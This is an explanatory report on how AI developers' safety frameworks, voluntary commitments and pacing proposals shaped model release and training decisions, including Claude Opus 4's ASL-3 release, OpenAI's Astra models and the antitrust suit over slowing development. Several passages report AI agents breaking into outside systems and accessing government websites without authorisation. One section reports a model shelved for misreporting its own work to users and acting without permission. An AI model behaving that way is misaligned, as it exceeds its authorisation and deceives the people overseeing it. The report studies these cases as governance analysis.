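Developers tested models and published the results before making any of these promises. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangers, and the group that became METR checked whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. OpenAI described this work in a system card published with the model, four months before the first White House commitments. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had proposed model cards years earlier. When the leading companies promised internal testing, expert red-teaming and publication, they were mostly promising what they already did.

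Government testing, by contrast, began only after the first White House promises, and CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came almost three years after them. The companies handed over unreleased models with the safeguards removed, which they had not routinely done for governments before. The agreements made this possible, whatever each company's reason for signing.

Companies that have not signed the commitments also test their models, though they tend to disclose less. DeepSeek, which signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, released its R1 model in January 2025 and published safety results with a journal article that September. This suggests that developers may test for commercial or scientific reasons without a commitment, and that non-signers are under less pressure to publish by release day, though signers have also published late.

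No government institute's finding is publicly known to have stopped a release. Developers have held models back after their own tests, and in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, but in that case the developer was not acting on an institute's advice. Perhaps the institutes found nothing serious enough to justify a halt, developers fixed the worst flaws in time, or some findings arrived too late to affect the decision. For each model, the institutes could publish the dates on which they received access and reported their findings, alongside the release date. These dates would show whether the developer had the findings before it made its decision, without revealing any flaw to an attacker.

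## Decisions to delay, restrict or withhold models

Developers write safety frameworks to plan in advance what to do when a test goes badly. By the time a model is ready, staff have spent months on it and a competitor may be about to release a similar one. Anyone who wants to delay the release then has a better chance if the company has already promised to wait.

### How a framework acts on a release

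Most published frameworks follow roughly this sequence:

1. Staff test the model for a dangerous skill, often with its safeguards removed.
2. They compare the results with a capability threshold.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards.
4. A named person or committee decides whether the safeguards are good enough.
5. The company releases the model, releases it with restrictions, or waits.

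A company can therefore still sell a model that reaches a threshold. The required safeguards make the release more expensive, but they delay it only if they are not ready. Of the two such levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development, because a model that can attack well-protected systems on its own could do damage before any customer uses it.

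Test results are often ambiguous, so the framework's rule for doubtful cases matters a lot. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, and a model gets 70 on a test that could easily be wrong by 15 points. If the company must add safeguards only once tests show that the model has reached the threshold, it can release the model as usual. If it must add them unless tests show that the model is well below the threshold, it must either add the safeguards or get clearer test results before release.

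### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy took the stricter approach in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Under the policy, a model needed protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), instead of the ordinary ASL-2, if it reached a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines this threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic explained that a model also needed ASL-3 protections if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

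The system card for the two models gives the marks Anthropic had set for its biological tests, and these results for Opus 4.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out the need for ASL-3; above 80% points to it | 83% |
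| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Knowledge of biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat experts on 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A complete, workable design that gets past screening | Not achieved |
| General laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four tasks | Three of four |

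Opus 4 passed two of the seven marks outright, but Anthropic discounted one of them because the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also passed it. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They saw substantially more risk in some stages of developing a weapon, but also errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail.

The result of the planning trial was too imprecise to settle much by itself. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet and averaged 25 per cent on Deloitte's marking scheme. The group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 13 points for each average. If both averages could be off by that much, the true ratio between them could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3,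 a range that includes both of the company's thresholds.

The trial also could not have reached the upper mark, the fivefold result that Anthropic associated with significant added risk, because the control group scored 25 per cent and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unreachable if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The company could therefore have taken a warning only from a result near the lower mark of 2.8, and it treated 2.53 as close enough to leave the question open.

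The Frontier Red Team wrote up the results, and a separate team criticised its report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both documents and made the decision. They could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though they had not concluded that it had, and they released it under ASL-3. They released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

The decision on Sonnet 4 required more judgement than the policy's wording suggests. Anthropic would have ruled out concern if the model had scored below 50 per cent on the two virology tasks, but it scored 55 and 63.5 per cent. The system card reports only that the model stayed below the upper threshold. Other evidence was in the model's favour, including a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial and Deloitte's view that it performed much like its predecessor. But a stricter officer could have applied the same policy and put both models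 under ASL-3.

### What ASL-3 added and what it cost

The policy required the safeguards on such a model to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous skill, and it listed seven criteria without prescribing a technology. Anthropic mainly used classifiers, which are smaller programs built on language models. They check users' requests and the model's replies, and block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company supplemented them with slower, more powerful monitoring, payments to outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the classifiers when someone found a jailbreak. Some vetted customers can use the model without these classifiers, for example because their legitimate research would trigger them.

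The security half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic added more than 100 controls, including a requirement that a second person approve an employee's access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out the weights, which are very large files. The standard does not cover state hackers who target the company specifically or insiders with access to the weights.

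Anthropic reported three main costs:

- The classifiers need "moderate" extra computing power. The company gave no figure.
- They sometimes block legitimate requests.
- Security and related work occupied 5.2 per cent of employees, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent that the policy anticipated.

Anthropic did not report delaying the release of Opus 4. As far as outsiders can tell, the policy changed the terms on which customers got the model but not the release date.

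Whether the safeguards made the world safer depends on whether the tests measured the right thing. Ho and Berg (2025) raised that question within weeks of the release, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic itself calls written planning exercises much weaker than real-world evidence, because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and manual skill. The quality of the tests matters less to the narrower question of whether the promise affected the decision, since a company can follow its rule faithfully even if the rule relies on a poor test.

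### Why the policy probably mattered

Three facts suggest that the policy had an effect. Anthropic first published it long before anyone knew how Opus 4 would score. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic expected its next models to approach the threshold and started building the protections. The policy also barred it from releasing a model over the threshold without them, which gave engineers a deadline they would not otherwise have had.

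The treatment of Sonnet 4 is even better evidence. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity would have applied to both models, since the same company released them together, yet only Opus 4 got the stronger protections, and this difference matched the test results. A company thinking only of money would have left classifiers off both models, so a wish to protect margins on Sonnet 4, the cheaper model, does not explain the difference on its own.

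No security incident prompted the decision, and no law yet required developers to follow their own frameworks. Competition may have contributed, because a company that markets itself as careful benefits from being seen to take precautions. But the written rule explains better than reputation why that model got the safeguards when it did.

### Later cases

Most later decisions are harder to attribute, because several causes arrived together.

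| Case | Commitment invoked | Action | Duration | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI), July 2025 | "High" level for biology | Release with stronger safeguards | No known delay | Fear of liability; Anthropic's example two months earlier |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | Unclear | Access for selected partners only | February to June, by its chief executive's account | Cost of running a large model; publicity |
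| Training pause (OpenAI), summer 2026 | Partly the "Critical" cyber level | Pause in some training; largest run on hold | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Security incident in July |
| Training pause (Anthropic), summer 2026 | Unclear | Pause in training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Incidents that it disclosed in July; OpenAI's example |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), August to September 2026 | "Critical" cyber level | Delays in development; limits on cyber features | Release began after about four weeks; limits continued | July incident; legal duties; government interest |
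| Muse model (Meta), by mid-September 2026 | Unclear | Delay | Unconfirmed | Meta's own incident in August; pressure on the whole industry |
| Second training pause (OpenAI), September 2026 | None known | Pause in training of its most advanced models | End date unconfirmed | New incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | Internal standard for alignment | No release | A successor appeared on 17 November | Poor product quality; recent incidents; White House meeting |
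| Next Anthropic model, October to November 2026 | New standard for security and alignment | Delay to the start of training | At least six weeks, to January | Stock market listing; public criticism; pressure to slow down |

The ChatGPT agent case most resembles that of Opus 4. OpenAI had no definite proof that the product would help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated it as "High" as a precaution. It had set out plans for stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, a month before the release, so here too the rule existed before the decision.

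OpenAI took the same approach to hacking. After its models' scores had jumped by November 2025, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level it had already set for hacking. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "High".

The two cases from 2025 are better evidence about voluntary promises than the more dramatic actions of 2026, because in 2026 American developers also risked fines in California.

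Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches. The decision is consistent with security concerns about a model that is good at hacking, and no public incident had forced it. But it is unclear whether a threshold required the company to hold the model back or its leaders thought it wise. If it was their judgement, the case shows that a developer held back a model, but not that a promise caused it to.

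### OpenAI's summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI was also preparing GPT-6 Astra, which turned out to be much better at hacking than its predecessors. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the July incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.

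The dates help to separate the effect of the framework from that of the incident. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It did not conclude that Astra might be "Critical" until early August, so the framework cannot explain that restriction. OpenAI later also linked the two-week pause in training to the incident and the need to harden its systems.

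OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. In response, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also extended its monitoring, which already covered training and tests with tools, to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors raise an alarm about a serious breach and staff cannot dismiss it within 30 minutes, the activity should stop.

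This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored, a substantial amount for a company whose main constraint is often computing power. None of the other cases here includes a comparable figure. OpenAI also acknowledged that its approach would have to extend "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". That framework is built around capability thresholds and had not ensured that staff monitored every risky experiment.

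On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system, and turned them into working attacks. The company had restarted its largest training run four days before it confirmed the rating, and began releasing Astra two days after. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release.

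The highest threshold in the framework therefore led to a restricted release rather than a decision to withhold the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber features, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt ordinary users by wrongly blocking legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

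OpenAI judged that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it had some evidence for this. In tests designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse. But the company itself wrote the threshold, rated the model and decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and a different company with the same test results might have waited longer.

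It is also hard to say what OpenAI would have done with Astra without its framework. After July, its leaders had strong reasons to restrict a model that could attack other people's systems, including possible lawsuits and the attention of a government that buys its products. The framework probably affected how early they acted, because the company raised the alarm under a "cannot rule out" standard instead of waiting for proof, but it is less likely to be why they acted at all.

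Anthropic's pause that summer looks more like a reaction to events. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, and disclosed this after OpenAI had announced its own pause. Meta has said less about its delay of a Muse model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns when he mentioned the delay in September, a month after Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems.

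### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

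OpenAI delayed the model because of how it behaved. A capability threshold does not explain the decision, since the company had already released a model at the "Critical" level. Before the decision, OpenAI had adopted a loose rule in response to the July incident, saying in August that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Jain told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Thomas Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell where the bar was or whether an earlier model would have met it.

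There were other pressures that week. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models days earlier, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Its president was due at the White House the next day. The decision also had a commercial reason, since few businesses want an assistant that misreports its own work. Because safety and product quality favoured the same choice, the case is a weak test of whether the company would put safety before sales.

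Still, the decision meant that OpenAI lost the October launch of a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so the delay to customers was modest. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. If OpenAI follows this procedure, it will have fuller rules in place before the next difficult case.

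### Anthropic delays its next model

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. In the central passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he denies that any incident prompted the delay.

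That, taken at face value, rules out one of the three possible causes. There is also little evidence that a rule written beforehand was the cause, because Anthropic had only "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it met at the time, and it set the standard and postponed the training together. That leaves the company's own judgement and outside pressure, which was considerable. Amodei had called publicly for slower progress in September, so he would have looked inconsistent if his company had carried on at full speed. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies.

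Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone will decide when its security is good enough. The commentary concedes, though, that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, a compulsory document filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. Because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties, this disclosure is the best evidence of the voluntary delay and makes it likely that the schedule really moved.

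How much the delay hurts Anthropic is disputed. Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot when American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post adds that the company is moving many researchers from improving models to safety work. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later, so the products it currently earns money from were not affected. It has, however, held back general release of some newer models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says Amodei counts this among the company's "costly delays".

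Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence that they approved of it, because a major share index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy. Even if investors did approve, Anthropic may still lose customers next year to a rival that did not wait.

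The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, across its wider record, Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into a decision by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see. This account fits the cases in this section better than a single explanation would.

Two of Anthropic's commitments have yet to be tested. Amodei said the company would extend its six-week delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. However, unlike the six-week delay, the waiting period was set before the model it will apply to existed.

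### What companies do not announce

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. They choose which delays to announce and how to explain them, and a delay for safety sounds better than one caused by a software fault or a shortage of chips.

The more serious gap is in what the public knows about objections to models that were released anyway. Suppose safety staff object to 20 releases over several years (the numbers are invented). The company delays 5 of them and says so, and releases the other 15 without mentioning the objections. The public sees five objections and five delays, and could conclude that safety staff always prevail, when they lost three times out of four. Some delays stay hidden too. What Anthropic gave up over Mythos became clear only months later, and a company may quietly drop a model that it never announced.

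Interviews with staff are one of the few ways around this. Exame reports that in November Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees described unreleased models that were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control, and said the public might never get some of them. The companies were debating whether to keep such models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, but had announced neither. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk, because its own staff would still use it.

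## Why developers rewrite their commitments

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and dropped that promise in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made parts of their safety frameworks depend on what other developers do. A simple game-theory model shows why even a company that wants to be careful might make such changes.

### A game with two developers

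Suppose developers A and B each have a powerful model whose safeguards are not ready. Each can hold its model back or release it. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by releasing alone, since it can then win B's customers. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister saw in military AI.

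Now suppose both companies have promised to hold back, and breaking the promise lowers a company's payoff by p. A company that releases then gets 4 − p if the other holds back and 1 − p if the other releases, compared with 3 and 0 if it holds back. Holding back is better in both cases if p is greater than 1. But both companies will hold back only if both face the penalty. If only A faces it, A holds back and B releases, so A gets 0 and B gets 4.

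Where no law sets a penalty, any penalty has to come from people whose opinion matters to the company. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

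A company can also avoid the penalty for breaking a promise by withdrawing the promise first. If the penalty for withdrawing is less than 1, the company again gains by releasing, however heavy the penalty for a breach. The penalty for withdrawing does seem to be small. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but the developer may revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The withdrawal did not deter investors, though they might have paid more with the pledge in place.

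The payoff model is too simple in several ways. Developers release AI models year after year, so each can punish the other later. Suppose a company that releases alone gets 4 now but only 1 in every later round, because its rival stops holding back. Waiting is then better if the company values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But a company that expects the next big model to decide the race has little reason to fear retaliation. Developers can also choose something between waiting and full release, as they did with several models in 2026, and a reputation for care may attract enough business customers to pay for the wait. The table also leaves out the public, who might bear most of the harm.

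### New wording in three frameworks

The three oldest frameworks have all moved towards rules that take rivals into account.

| Framework | Earlier rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Pause training if safeguards cannot keep up (2023) | Take some measures whatever rivals do, and recommend others for the whole industry; pause only if leaders judge that two conditions hold (February 2026) |
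| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Do not release a model whose risk is still "high" after safeguards (2023) | Release at "High" capability with sufficient safeguards; OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Put release or development on hold, or take further precautions, if safeguards are not ready (2024) | Whether DeepMind adopts the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones (February 2025) |

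Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call Anthropic's revision the most significant so far. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a pause now depends on two judgements by Anthropic's leadership. Press reports at the time described these as whether Anthropic leads the AI race and whether the risk of catastrophe is significant.

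Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for rewriting its policy. First, its test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. For example, its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Slower laboratory trials tend to finish after a more powerful model has appeared. Second, Washington had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the old policy foresaw for later models. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

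Ambiguous test results are the weakest of these reasons for dropping a pause. Anthropic already had a rule for doubtful results, which it had applied to Claude Opus 4, and it said the uncertainty mainly weakened its case for others to act. The difficulty of acting alone explains more of the decision. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation. Mentat quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, this "could result in a world that is less safe". That could be true, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument to justify never pausing.

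According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed revisions, and the company had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Critics reply that employees had repeatedly described the pledge to them as binding. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that the pledge's reputation rested partly on what employees said about it rather than on its text.

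The new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum over military uses of Claude, but none of Anthropic's published reasons concerns the military. The game suggests why the company might give up this promise in the same week that it kept its two military limits. Anthropic lost a large customer by refusing the Pentagon, but an open-ended pause could have left it behind the other leading developers.

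OpenAI's clause is based on the idea that strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm if a criminal can already get dangerous help from another company's. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and the rival's 4, this last condition would let OpenAI drop to 5, and a third company with a similar clause could then cite both to justify weakening its own. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, told Fortune that competitive pressure rather than safety governed OpenAI's decisions. The company does not appear to have invoked the clause publicly.

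Google DeepMind gives a similar reason. Its framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they do society much less good if only one developer uses them. This is more plausible for security than for checks on whether a model obeys instructions. A thief who wants a powerful model can steal it from the least secure company, which limits the value of one developer's security. But a developer that checks its own model reduces a risk that its rivals' choices do not affect.

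### Pauses after the pledge

Anthropic's revision makes it possible to compare its conduct with and without the pledge. In summer 2026, some months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused part of its training for several weeks, and later that year it postponed the training of its next model. No comparable pause is publicly known from the two and a half years when the pledge applied. Anthropic therefore did not need the pledge to pause.

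The pledge may still have worked as a deadline for engineers, as it seems to have done before Claude Opus 4. If so, it would have led to better safeguards and few pauses. Anthropic says that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", especially its classifiers. It also credits the policy with encouraging similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind "within a few months", although DeepMind's took eight months. Anthropic made these claims while explaining why it was changing the policy, so it had some reason to play down the policy's value, but also some to present the past two years as a success.

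Other things besides the promise changed between the two periods. By summer 2026 the models were more capable, Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI had announced a pause of its own. The old pledge covered models that reached capability thresholds before their safeguards were ready, so it might not have required a pause after those break-ins.

Anthropic also chose how long its pauses would last. Under the old pledge, a pause would have had to last until the safeguards met the policy's standard, perhaps for many months while rivals moved ahead. Nobody knows whether the company would have accepted such a pause, because it withdrew the pledge before it had to decide. Anthropic said the first demanding set of safeguards came at "reasonable costs", and it changed the policy when the next set looked too burdensome.

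### Making restraint depend on rivals

A company can avoid being the only one to hold back by promising to do so only if its rivals do. In the game, A then incurs the penalty p only if it releases while B holds back. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q to A on average and releasing is worth (4 − p)q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when pq is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, holding back is better for A only if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back.

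A conditional promise depends on what each company knows about the others. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). More rivals make the problem worse. If each of five rivals has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent. Tech Trenches made the same objection to a pledge from Anthropic in June 2026, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because it applied only if every rival slowed down too.

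In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that Altman told staff the company might slow down and seek coordination with others before Amodei published his own proposal.

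In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which would make it easier to verify promises about pace. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step would be to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei wants training to continue at a slower pace. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which he prefers regulation of all American frontier developers, since it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate.

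Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared, but governments did not. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (reported in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). China Daily objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

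Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader gains if everyone slows down equally, because its lead lasts longer. This is a good reason to let someone else set the limits, but it does not show that the limits are unnecessary.

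### The antitrust problem

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. In the game, both companies earn more when both hold back, as do two oil companies that agree to pump less. A court therefore cannot distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel by the companies' gains, and has to consider why they agreed and how the agreement affects everyone else.

Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable, and they cite the July letter and the chief executives' public replies to Amodei as evidence. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down for safety on its own, and object only to companies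 agreeing to do so together.

The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Praising a competitor's essay is not clearly an agreement to train models more slowly, and the companies had not announced a shared limit. If they did agree on one, good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts have been more tolerant of industries that set common technical standards, so a shared test for dangerous capabilities would probably be easier to defend than a shared delay.

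Amodei had asked for the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They may have had different steps in mind, since each company can give evaluators access on its own, but a joint limit on progress requires the kind of agreement that the law restricts. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that an American waiver would also leave the companies exposed in Europe, where they have nobody to ask for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

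### What the companies have done since

As of early December, the developers do not appear to have agreed on a common limit to the pace of development. The White House Accord of September covers internal controls and auditors, not pace. The United States and China have arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not limit the pace either.

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and its CEO, Amodei, proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment that the company may extend. The wait he proposes for the industry is four to six times as long, which gives a rare measure of the gap between what a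 developer will do alone and what it says everyone should do.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

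In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The company suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

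The measure has serious weaknesses as a shared limit. Perplexity depends on the text a company uses for the test and on how the model divides that text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and does not fully capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Outsiders cannot check the perplexity figures OpenAI has published because they come from tests on its internal code. The proposal also includes no role for government and no means of enforcement. In *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, The Information reports that Altman took staff through three ideas for pacing that the industry has discussed, and doubts that all frontier developers will easily agree on one.

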